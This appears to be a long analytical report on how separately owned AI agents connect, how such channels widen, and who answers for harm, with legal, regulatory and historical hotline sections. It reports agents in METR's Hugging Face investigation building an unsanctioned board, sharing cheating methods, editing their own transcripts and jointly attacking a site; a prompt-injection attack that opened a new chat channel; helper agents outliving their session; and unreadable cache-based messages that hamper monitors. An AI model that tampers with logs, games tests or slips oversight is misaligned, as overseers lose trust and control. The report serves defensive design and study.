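Reid and colleagues compare automatic pauses across a market to the circuit breakers that stop trading on stock exchanges. An operator could watch how many agents switch supplier at once, slow them down at one threshold and stop them at a higher one. The operator would have to choose the thresholds carefully, since a Christmas rush can look like a fault. An attacker could also trigger a pause to stop a rival from trading.

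### More records than people can read

The Hugging Face investigation shows that records can quickly become too large for people to review. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Using AI to analyse the material cost about $400,000, and METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity. The investigators then had to worry about whether the AI's account of the other agents was accurate.

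A dispute over boxes would involve far fewer records, and investigators could use the order number to rule out most of them. But a planted instruction that had spread through twenty firms could produce a similar amount of material, and no single company could hand it all over.

According to Henry, METR also found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful changes. The changes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Firms should therefore have separate software write the log, as the gateways do in the box order, and keep it where the agent can't change it.

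Some firms will be reluctant to show their records. The box maker's messages may reveal how it sets prices, and the retailer's may contain customers' details. The firms could give an independent auditor access only to the disputed order. The retailer could also have its agent work with placeholders such as "customer ID", as Reid and colleagues suggest, and let separate software fill in the real details when it sends a message. The agent's logs would then contain nothing about the customer. Encryption is less of an obstacle for the two firms because they can record messages before encrypting them or after decrypting them, but a hub's operator can't.

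### Messages that people can't read

Even readable messages can carry hidden meaning, although OpenAI has seen no evidence of this in Astra's written reasoning. Other methods of communication, already under development, are openly unreadable because models exchange their internal representations instead of text.

When a language model reads text, it stores a set of numbers for each token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process the token again. Ordinarily, the sending model writes a message one token at a time, and the receiving model builds its own cache by reading it. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes software that joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's own instructions, so the receiver can continue from there without a written message.

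This works most easily between copies of the same model. Different models usually need a learned translation, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) built a small translator that made communication 8.5 times as fast as text. When both models had the same context, their 13-megabyte version could also be more accurate than an earlier 956-megabyte translator. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needed no trained translator, and the receiving model began its reply up to 12.2 times sooner than with text.

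The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent improvements over text on tests of mathematics, common sense and coding. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which the internal channel matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit that found agents can appear to communicate through this channel even when it carries little information. The speed gains therefore look more reliable than the accuracy gains.

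The research is growing quickly, and *Beyond tokens*, a survey from June 2026, covers 18 main methods. But these methods have not yet reached ordinary products. Both *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describe agents in deployed systems as communicating only in natural language.

Separately governed firms also have a commercial reason to avoid the method. A cache represents everything the sender has read, not just what it would have put in a message. If the box maker's agent had read the firm's confidential price list, the cache could reveal the lowest price the firm would accept. The risk would be much smaller between two divisions of one company.

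Sending a cache instead of text could make oversight much harder. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per layer for each token would send about a million bits per token, compared with at most 15.6 bits for a token of text. Much of the cache is redundant, so it holds far less useful information than that, but a gateway would have no words to search or fields to check. Someone could also alter the cache in transit without a reader noticing. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark to detect such changes, but the watermark wouldn't reveal what the cache meant.

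Researchers can partly translate a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe that activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but hadn't written this. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description may still be wrong.

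The method also starts from copies of the model under study, so to use it on the retailer's messages, the box maker would need a copy of the retailer's model or would have to trust the retailer's translation. The box maker could avoid this problem by accepting only text and structured data. Replies would then start a few seconds later, which matters little for an order of boxes that takes days to make.

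## How does a narrow channel grow into a broad one?

A form with five fields is easy to test and monitor, but adding fields makes that harder. Firms change their software constantly, usually for sensible reasons, and a channel that began with one job may end up doing several. Scope creep is the growth of a channel beyond its approved purpose through steps that each look small.

Scholars of databases and surveillance call this problem function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications used the term every year but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Such a change is hard to notice until someone compares what the system does now with what it did at first. A stock report that starts to cover a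 sixth size of box hasn't crept, because it still does the same job. If a new contract openly turns the report into an ordering system, that isn't creep either, because everyone can see the change and argue about it.

*Purpose and Function Creep by Design* (2013) applied the idea to the Internet of Things, where devices start data transfers with no person directly involved. Agents add to the problem because they can also request new data and act on it.

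### Five steps from a stock report to a purchase

Suppose the retailer and the box maker had started with something much narrower than A2A, and had widened it over a year:

| Stage | What changed | Who approved it | Why it looked minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. January | The box maker's system reports its stock of each box size every hour, and the retailer's agent can't reply | Both firms' security teams, after a full review | The link carries only numbers, in one direction |
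| 2. March | The box maker adds an optional notes field | The two developers who maintain the link | It explains whether "4,000 in stock" includes boxes promised to other customers |
| 3. May | The retailer's agent can ask questions and reserve boxes for 48 hours | A buyer at the retailer and a sales manager at the box maker | Reservations cost nothing and expire |
| 4. August | The agent can turn a reservation into an order, which a buyer must confirm | The retailer's head of purchasing | A person still makes every purchase |
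| 5. November | Orders under $5,000 go through without confirmation | A purchasing manager, who changes one setting | The buyer had confirmed 392 of the last 400 orders |

Each approval was reasonable given the stage before it, but together they let text from outside the retailer reach an agent that can spend the retailer's money. If a planted sentence in the notes field led the agent to place forty orders of $4,900 in a day, the retailer would have committed $196,000 before anyone checked the orders.

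The security teams might have accepted even this arrangement if it had a daily spending limit, but nobody asked them. The developers had no reason to think about payments in March, because the link couldn't make any then. The purchasing manager had probably never heard of the notes field. The most junior people handled the March change because it mattered least to the business, though it was perhaps the year's most important change for security.

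### New messages, permissions and participants

The May change added new message types. A2A's extension mechanism makes such additions fairly easy, and the standards themselves also grow. Kang and Diponegoro note that MCP added a way for a server to request a person's input during a task, and that ERC-8004 added reputation records about six months after researchers pointed out the gap. Many additions are improvements. The approval field that A2A lacks would itself be an extension, so a rule against all additions would also block some safeguards.

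A commentary from O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that slow, custom integration used to hold firms back by forcing them to discuss who was responsible for what. With agent protocols, adding a connection can take only a configuration change. This is one practitioner's impression of corporate AI teams, but it describes a real drawback of the easy integration that makes A2A attractive.

People can put new kinds of information in a free-text field without changing the format. A salesperson at the box maker might start putting discounts in the notes, and the retailer's agent might start considering them when it reserves boxes. The field is still called "notes", so nothing prompts a review. Information in structured fields can also spread further than people expect. In O'Reilly's example, a team adds a customer's mood to the information its agents share, to make the service more personal,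 and every outside agent further down the chain then receives it too.

Permissions tend to accumulate because people notice a missing one when work stops, while an unnecessary one causes no trouble until somebody misuses it. Even when someone reduces a permission, the change may not take effect. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers and realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000. The company lowers the limit in its own system, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

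Delegation brings in new participants. If the box maker's agent passes overflow orders to another manufacturer's agent, the retailer still officially has one channel, but a third firm may now be reading its messages. Because agents tend to trust one another's requests, an agent that lacks permission to do something can also ask an agent that has permission to do it, which Reid and colleagues call a confused deputy failure. If an agent launches helpers, they may keep running after it has stopped.

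A channel also becomes harder to close as people come to depend on it. In January, the retailer could have replaced the stock report with a phone call. By November, it may have cut its reserve of boxes from three weeks to three days because the agent reorders so quickly, and the employee who used to call suppliers may have moved to another job. Koops lists ratchet effects, changes that are easy to make and hard to reverse, among the ideas related to function creep. Dependence can weaken the other checks too, since a manager who needs a channel to stay open has little incentive to check whether it's safe.

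### When people stop checking

The November change was based on the buyer's record of confirming 98% of orders. That record could mean that the agent had become reliable or that the buyer had stopped reading the orders before confirming them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the second. Users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to take individual actions. In a separate study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command while working with the agent, and only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

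By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with its automatic check. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, and the agents had a single owner. Still, someone confirming box orders probably wouldn't be much more careful than the testers by the 400th order.

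People did look more carefully at bigger requests. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the coding agent presented. The retailer might therefore get more real oversight by asking its buyer to approve a monthly purchasing plan than by asking for 400 separate confirmations.

It is less clear that experienced users make up for approving more by watching more closely. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent work longer but interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. But The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same study that they don't intervene much more often.

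The retailer could test its buyer by putting known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the buyer catches, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If the buyer stopped three of twenty obviously wrong orders, automatic approval would remove little protection, but the August change would have been justified by protection that mostly didn't exist.

### Growth that nobody approves

A person decided on every change so far, even if carelessly, but agents can also widen a channel while they are running. Reid and colleagues call it "substrate escape" when someone induces an agent to act outside the systems its owner governs. The substrate is whatever carries the messages, such as a network or a protocol. For example, the box maker's agent might suggest continuing a negotiation at a different web address. If the retailer's agent agrees, the conversation bypasses the gateway and its filters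 and logs.

Reid and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Zenity Labs used planted instructions to make an OpenClaw agent create a new chat connection. The agent then took messages from an attacker's Telegram bot through that connection. The demonstration proves that the attack is possible but not that it's common.

Agents may add new channels on their own initiative, without an attacker. In the AI Village experiment, agents tasked with interacting with outside agents built a public page for others to contact them. They added files that other agents could read, changed their conventions when these caused difficulties, and listed themselves in public directories of agents. They weren't disobeying, because they had permission to make contact. A firm that gave its purchasing agent a similarly broad goal might still be surprised by how many channels the agent had added.

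Reid and colleagues recommend technical containment to prevent this kind of growth. The firm lists the services its agent can reach and blocks everything else, and the agent treats any address from another party as information, never as an instruction to connect. Better review meetings won't prevent the growth, because the agent doesn't submit its plans for review.

### The message board of July 2026

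The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had created an unsanctioned message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help with a task that a flaw in the test had made impossible. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. Agents often posted questions and requests that first evening, but they soon turned to sharing information, mostly about ways to cheat. Large joint projects followed, in which one agent gave out hundreds of assignments and others passed on parts of their work. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board were attacking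 Hugging Face, and METR estimates that about 60% of the messages and files related to the attack.

A request for help therefore grew into a coordinated break-in in less than three days. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it fell outside their tasks. The breakdown of messages is approximate, partly because METR's records lack a small share of the communication.

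The incident shows that isolation can fail even when nobody has approved a channel, and that systems can change how they use an improvised channel faster than people are likely to review it. For example, a firm that inspected its channels every quarter would have missed the entire incident.

The lesson applies only indirectly to agents with different owners, because all of these agents belonged to OpenAI. They were taking the same test and shared the aim of fooling its scoring system, which made cooperation unusually easy. A retailer's agent and a box maker's agent have partly opposed aims and would have less reason to cooperate. But OpenAI had authority over every agent and still didn't prevent the attack. Two firms would probably find a similar attack harder to stop if each could see only half of the exchange.

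### Does the first step lead to the last?

The 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* is the best-known fictional version of this fear. An American defence computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. The two machines start with simple arithmetic and soon develop a language that nobody else understands. When the governments cut the link, the computers use nuclear missiles to force them to restore it. The film shows what people may fear when they object to even a harmless first message, though it isn't evidence that any of this would happen.

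Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, offers a more useful test from law. It counts any case where a first decision materially raises the chance that other people will later make a second, worse one. The test depends on whether those people will distinguish between the two decisions, not on whether someone could. Reporting stock is obviously different from spending money, but the purchasing manager in November was comparing orders that needed a click with orders that didn't.

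Volokh distinguishes several ways one step can lead to another, and at least three apply to channels. The first step may make the next one easier. Once the firms have a contract, a gateway and a set of keys, adding a new message type might take an afternoon. People may also ignore changes that seem too small to be worth their time, as the security teams could easily have done with the notes field. Finally, an existing channel can change attitudes, because people assume that something already in use must be acceptable.

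These mechanisms don't operate everywhere. Volokh lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible, both of which work by making confiscation easier to carry out. Slippery slopes are also less likely when decision-makers have unlimited time and think each choice through, though few purchasing managers have that much time.

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* points out that steps in law and policy usually need a justification. Steps in widening a channel usually do too, and this gives people a way to stop it from growing. If the January approval had stated that the link was safe because it carried only numbers and allowed no reply, the notes field would have visibly broken the first condition, and the reservations would have broken the second.

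Some channels do stay narrow. TCAS still handles only collision avoidance, and a data diode remains one-way unless somebody installs different hardware. Reid and colleagues found that concerns about reputation and regulation have also kept companies' customer-facing agents narrow. Risk assessors often refuse to approve behaviour that they can't list in advance, so many agent systems never get past the experimental stage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, and needn't let it rise with the agent's abilities.

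In these cases, widening the channel is expensive or physically difficult, or requires permission from somebody with a reason to refuse. An ordinary software link between two trading partners has none of these obstacles unless the firms create them, and both firms usually profit from adding features. The slippery-slope argument is therefore fairly strong for a commercial link that a few developers can change, and much weaker for one that hardware or an international standard limits.

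Taking the argument too far can also lead to what Volokh calls a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which people reject a beneficial first step only because they fear what might follow. The retailer would lose a useful stock report if it refused the January link for fear of automatic purchases. Volokh suggests that firm limits can make first steps easier to accept, just as a constitutional right can make people more willing to vote for a small restriction. People who want more contact between agents therefore also have reason to support limits on how channels grow.

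### How to keep a channel narrow

If an approval has an expiry date, the channel closes unless someone renews it. Had the January approval lasted six months, someone would have had to renew it in July, when the link already carried notes and reservations. The reviewer should compare the channel with its original purpose, because a comparison with last month's version would miss most of the growth. Renewals can become as automatic as the buyer's confirmations, so a few substantial reviews are probably better than many small ones.

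The agent's credentials should expire as well. Reid and colleagues explain that decentralised identity systems already use short-lived credentials because they have no reliable way of notifying everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Frequent renewal works badly for agents that run for months, but the firm could renew the credentials automatically each day while the six-month approval stands. Time limits on helper agents would stop any that outlived the agent that launched them.

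Requiring fresh approval for each new message type would have caught the May and August changes. The gateway can enforce this by rejecting any type that isn't on its list, provided whoever wants the new type can't also edit the list. O'Reilly proposes authorising a defined scope instead of a whole connection. The scope would state a purpose for every shared field and clearly separate operations that only read information from those that bind the firm. A purpose such as "explains stock figures" wouldn't stop a salesperson from putting discounts in the notes, but an auditor who read a sample would know the discounts didn't belong there.

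The reviewer also has to consider how a new feature works with the old ones, since the danger in November came from combining automatic orders with the notes field. A channel with five features has ten pairs to check, while one with forty has 780. Some problems also involve three features at once. Such a review is practical only while the channel is small, which is a good reason to start early.

Some limits should depend on what the agent can do. O'Reilly recommends a new review whenever the underlying model changes, because the agent may behave differently even though its Agent Card looks the same. A more capable model might act on notes that its predecessor ignored. After each upgrade, the retailer could return to human confirmation until the new agent had passed the old one's tests. The box maker can't see when the retailer upgrades, so the contract would have to require the retailer to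 give notice. For the most serious risks, such as agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, Reid and colleagues suggest using only models below a certain level of capability, but they concede that it is mainly up to AI laboratories and safety researchers to find that level.

Fixed limits are useful with any model. A daily cap of $10,000 would have blocked all but the first two of the forty fraudulent orders. The agent should also check its current authority immediately before each commitment, which would have prevented the server purchase.

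Finally, firms should practise closing the channel. The retailer could switch it off for a day every quarter and have employees order boxes by phone. Reid and colleagues recommend that firms do something similar in testing, by removing agents or delaying their replies to see whether the rest of the system recovers. A rehearsal would show whether every helper agent stops and whether anyone still knows whom to call. It would also show how much the retailer depends on the channel. If the warehouse holds three days' worth of boxes and a phone order takes five days to arrive, the retailer can't safely close the channel until it holds more stock.

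The first rehearsal should take place in a quiet week, and the box maker should take part. When the link comes back, the retailer's agent might resend every unanswered order, so the box maker should be ready to catch duplicates.

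## Who may open a channel, and who answers for what passes through it?

Both firms have to agree to open a channel, but either can close its end without asking the other. Marketplaces and some regulators can set conditions on links between firms' agents, but on the open internet nobody is in charge. Responsibility is often clearer than authority, at least for contracts, because a firm that lets software make deals will usually have to honour them.

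### Who can permit or forbid a link

The retailer and the box maker don't need anyone else's permission to connect their agents. Their supply contract can state which agents may connect, what those agents may agree to and who can suspend the link. In a marketplace, the operator sets these terms and can exclude an agent that breaks them.

Regulators can restrict links between AI systems in particular sectors, often through rules that predate AI agents. US health privacy law generally requires a hospital to sign a contract with an outside company before the company handles patient records for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders against preset limits before the orders reach an exchange. Both rules would still apply if an agent did the work. Competition law also limits what competing companies' agents may tell each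 other.

Standards bodies have less direct power, since anyone can use a published protocol. Many are now working on agents. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) lists nine organisations or types of organisation with AI projects, but finds less duplication than people might expect. A standards body could gain influence by certifying agents if marketplaces or insurers refused to deal with uncertified ones.

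Reid and colleagues find that in open environments, no one has the standing to give every agent an identity or to enforce a shutdown. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has little reason to identify anyone else's, and no one issues identities to agents that people run on their own computers. Websites once had a similar problem with encryption, until a non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but none had done so by August 2026.

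A firm can still turn away unidentified agents if it can recognise them as agents. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns that people often give agents their own passwords, which makes the agents hard to distinguish from customers. A customer who does this opens a channel that the firm never approved. Employees can also open unapproved channels from inside the firm. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes unapproved use of agents as widespread and argues that directors may have to answer for the resulting harm, because they ought to have known about it.

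### A purchase made on old authority

A firm can lose control of a deal even when it approved the channel, as an example from Reid and colleagues shows. A company's agent was negotiating a server purchase in an online marketplace, and maintenance problems stretched the negotiation over several days. During that time a manager cut the agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000, but the agent closed the deal on its old authority.

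If the price was $18,000, the company would probably have to honour the deal, because the seller received an order from the company's agent and couldn't see a limit stored in its systems. The legal doctrine of apparent authority leads to the same result for human agents. A firm that has led sellers to believe an employee can make certain purchases can't escape a deal by privately changing the employee's instructions.

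If the company refused the servers, it would normally have to cover the seller's loss. A seller that found another customer at $16,500 would have lost $1,500, plus the cost of finding that customer. The loss could be larger if the seller had enough servers for both customers, because the seller would have missed a whole sale. The company might try to recover some of that money from the supplier of its access system, but software contracts often cap such claims. Reid and colleagues also attribute the error to how the system was implemented, and the company itself may be at fault for that.

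The result could differ if the seller had known about the lower limit, or if the marketplace allowed buyers to cancel. Otherwise, Reid and colleagues expect that the company would have to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

Making the buyer pay seems fair here, because it could easily have prevented the mistake. The company could have had the agent recheck its limit before committing, or set its access system to cancel the agent's old credential when the manager changed the limit, so that the agent had to request a new one. Requiring a person to approve the final price would also have worked. A cooling-off period would have helped only if the manager had learned of the deal before it ended.

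The seller could also ask for proof that the agent's authority was current. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for secure logins, argues that agents' purchases need human authorisation and limits that others can verify. But a buyer that reveals a $10,000 limit invites the seller to ask for $10,000. Reid and colleagues describe a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove a claim such as "sufficient funds" without revealing the account balance. The same method could confirm that the agent may spend $9,200. The seller would have to be limited to one check, on the agreed price, because otherwise it could keep testing higher figures until it found the limit.

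### How the law treats a commitment made by software

US law accepted contracts made by machines long before language models. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The Act also gives firms a reason to carry out the checks they agree on. Suppose the retailer and the box maker agree to compare quantities before each order, but only the retailer does so. If a typing error turns 10,000 boxes into 100,000 and the box maker's check would have caught it, the retailer may be able to avoid the effect of the error. The Act would help less with the server purchase, where the message accurately stated the agent's order.

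Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades between programs in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, but a majority of the court held that it had no right to. To decide whether B2C2 had unfairly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the program always responded the same way to the same inputs.

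That reasoning is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, which may answer the same message differently each time. Its developers didn't choose its prices, and the employee who wrote its instructions may not have foreseen the deal. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts, or whether to judge the agent's messages as if an employee had written them. The second approach would at least stop a firm from benefiting from its own inattention.

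Courts have been reluctant to excuse firms that blame their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The case was a small claim by a human customer, so it is only modest evidence of how courts would treat dealings between two firms' agents.

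A supplier may sometimes share responsibility. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court let a claim proceed on the basis that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants, rather than the software itself, had acted as the employers' legal agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility or whether anyone validly granted the authority. That is true of the protocols, but ordinary contract law would often identify the responsible firm anyway, as in the server purchase. The gap is more serious when a task passes through several firms or nobody knows who owns an agent. The paper promotes its own remedy, a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company and checks its actions against machine-readable legal terms. A registry would make the owner easier to find,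 but it wouldn't settle which of two careful firms should bear a loss.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Two firms can divide losses between themselves by contract, but they can't sign away the claims of outsiders. If a link between two wholesalers caused both to fail, their contract wouldn't stop a hospital from suing, though the hospital would often have to prove negligence. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that firms will find it increasingly hard to call an agent's misbehaviour unforeseeable. Courts ask whether a firm could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and published incidents have made many kinds of harm well known.

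Under strict liability, the firm that deployed the agent would have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful. This would help outsiders, who can't inspect either firm's agent and may be unable to prove what went wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* objects that strict liability could deter firms from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. With two firms involved, a court would also have to divide the damages between them. One workable rule would let the hospital recover its full losses from either wholesaler and leave the wholesalers to share the cost under their contract.

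California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify what safeguards courts expect. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and cites incidents including the Hugging Face break-in. The case concerns one developer's duties to the public, so it probably won't decide how two firms should share a loss.

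### What public bodies have done

Governments have mostly written rules for individual systems and their makers. The work that deals most directly with separately governed agents is either research or voluntary guidance:

| Measure | Legal force | How far it covers contact between different owners' agents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's standards initiative | Voluntary | Promotes interoperability and security |
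| NIST's identity project | Voluntary | Starts with agents inside one organisation |
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | Covers some effects of interaction, one system at a time |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Mainly covers single agents |
| Australia's August 2026 report | None | Covers it directly |
| US bills | None yet | Mainly cover developers and their models |

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three areas of work as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. NIST warns in its own announcement that a lack of trust and interoperability could slow adoption. The initiative therefore aims to make connections between agents easier and safer, and leaves firms to choose which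 connections to allow.

NIST's project on agent identity is more specific. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action and whether its permissions could change with circumstances. Good answers to both questions would help prevent another server purchase. But the project's first stage covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

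The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published posts on common security mistakes and, in late October, on design principles (*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth, 2026). It also plans formal publications. The US government itself has no unified system across its agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

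The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to document how those systems interact with other AI systems, and to make them as resilient as possible to errors that arise from such contact. Each provider has these duties only for its own system, and nobody has to assess the combination. An agent that orders boxes probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since that category covers uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure. The Act also requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but it doesn't require them to tell another firm's agent.

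Reid and colleagues list Singapore's 2026 framework as guidance for single agents, but they draw on it for two controls between firms: labelling data with its origin and mapping which data will cross borders. Their report for the Australian government covers contact between owners in the most detail, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to anything.

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability could help the hospital if a model caused the wholesalers' failure, but might not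 if the failure came from a miscommunication between two sound models.

### Testing a link before it opens

Since few rules cover how two firms' agents work together, the firms have to test this themselves. Testing each agent alone would miss faults that appear only when they interact. In a joint trial, the retailer and the box maker could connect copies of their agents, using fake money and customer records. They could then deliberately lower the retailer's spending limit halfway through a negotiation, plant an instruction in a product description, or cut the connection just after an order.

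The firms would need to repeat each test many times. If the agents completed 300 realistic trial orders without a failure, the firms could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. (At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.) The firms would also need to limit the damage from failures, because a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly ten bad orders in every thousand.

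Reid and colleagues propose that firms sharing a marketplace or agreement make joint tests compulsory and run them in a common environment. A marketplace operator could provide the environment, though sellers might not trust an operator that also competed with them. An independent laboratory or industry body would be more neutral. A government institute might be best for critical services, because it could act for hospitals and others outside the contract.

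A common environment would also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose each of twenty firms trades with all the others and changes its agent four times a year. Each change affects 19 links, so testing every affected pair would take 20 × 4 × 19, or 1,520 joint trials a year. In a common environment, the firms could test each of the 80 updated agents against the whole group, although some faults might still appear only between particular partners.

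Firms have several reasons to resist. A realistic trial could reveal how an agent bargains, and a rival could use what it learned. Trials cost money, while much of the benefit goes to other firms and their customers. A failed test also creates a record that a harmed customer could use to show the firm knew about the danger. The neutral operator could reduce these worries by reporting only whether each agent passed and keeping the transcripts confidential, but some firms would probably take part only if a large customer or a regulator insisted.

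If a firm can't arrange a joint trial, Reid and colleagues suggest that it build plausible counterparties and test its agent against them. These tests provide weaker evidence because the firm has to guess how the real counterparties behave. Even a joint trial can't rule out that an agent will act differently once real money is involved, and the trial's results go out of date. In their example, a booking agent passes its tests against a handful of competitors and faces dozens six months later.

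### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Joint trials can also show whether anyone takes responsibility for the result as a whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams where every agent had the same owner and ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The test group had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treating only the 27 cases needed to reach 95%, at $4,000 each, and discharging everyone else, at $500 each, would have cost an average of $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

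A single agent generally made safer choices than a team of one manager and eight coders. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A firm therefore can't assume that a more capable model will remove the problem.

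The sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap between single agents and teams from 24 points to about four. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others, explains most of the gap. The evidence from the news task was weaker, with a consistent link for only one model.

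The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Telling every coder that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test agents with different owners, and separate ownership could strengthen or weaken the effect. A box maker's agent has even less reason to fix a problem at the retailer than a coder has to fix a teammate's work. But a firm that expects to pay for a bad order may check it more carefully than a teammate would.

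The remedy is also harder to copy, because neither firm is likely to let the other's safety lead change its software. The firms could write the safety document together and each name a person with the power to stop the channel. The contract would have to let either person stop it without first proving which firm was at fault, which could take weeks.

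## Should rival states let their AI systems talk to each other?

Two firms can include in their contract a right to shut down the channel between their AI systems, and sue if one of them ignores it. The United States and China can't do this, because no court or regulator has authority over both. They have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but people will send and receive those warnings. Connecting their AI systems directly would be much riskier, and the best case for it probably covers only short messages between machines that are about to collide.

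### The Moscow-Washington link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Soviet diplomats in Washington gave their cables to a telegraph company's messenger, as Ruhl (2024) recounts in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. The US government needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to build a direct line, which opened on 30 August.

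The Washington-Moscow hotline carried only typed text, although people often picture a red telephone. American operators typed in English, Soviet operators in Russian, and each side translated what it received. Text suited a crisis better than speech because an interpreter working live can miss a nuance, and a leader on the telephone may answer before thinking. A typed message gave its recipient time to consult advisers and left a record. The operators also exchanged regular test messages, so they would have noticed a failure quickly.

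The hotline was useful when one side's actions looked more hostile than they were. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war. A warning about a malfunctioning drone would serve much the same purpose.

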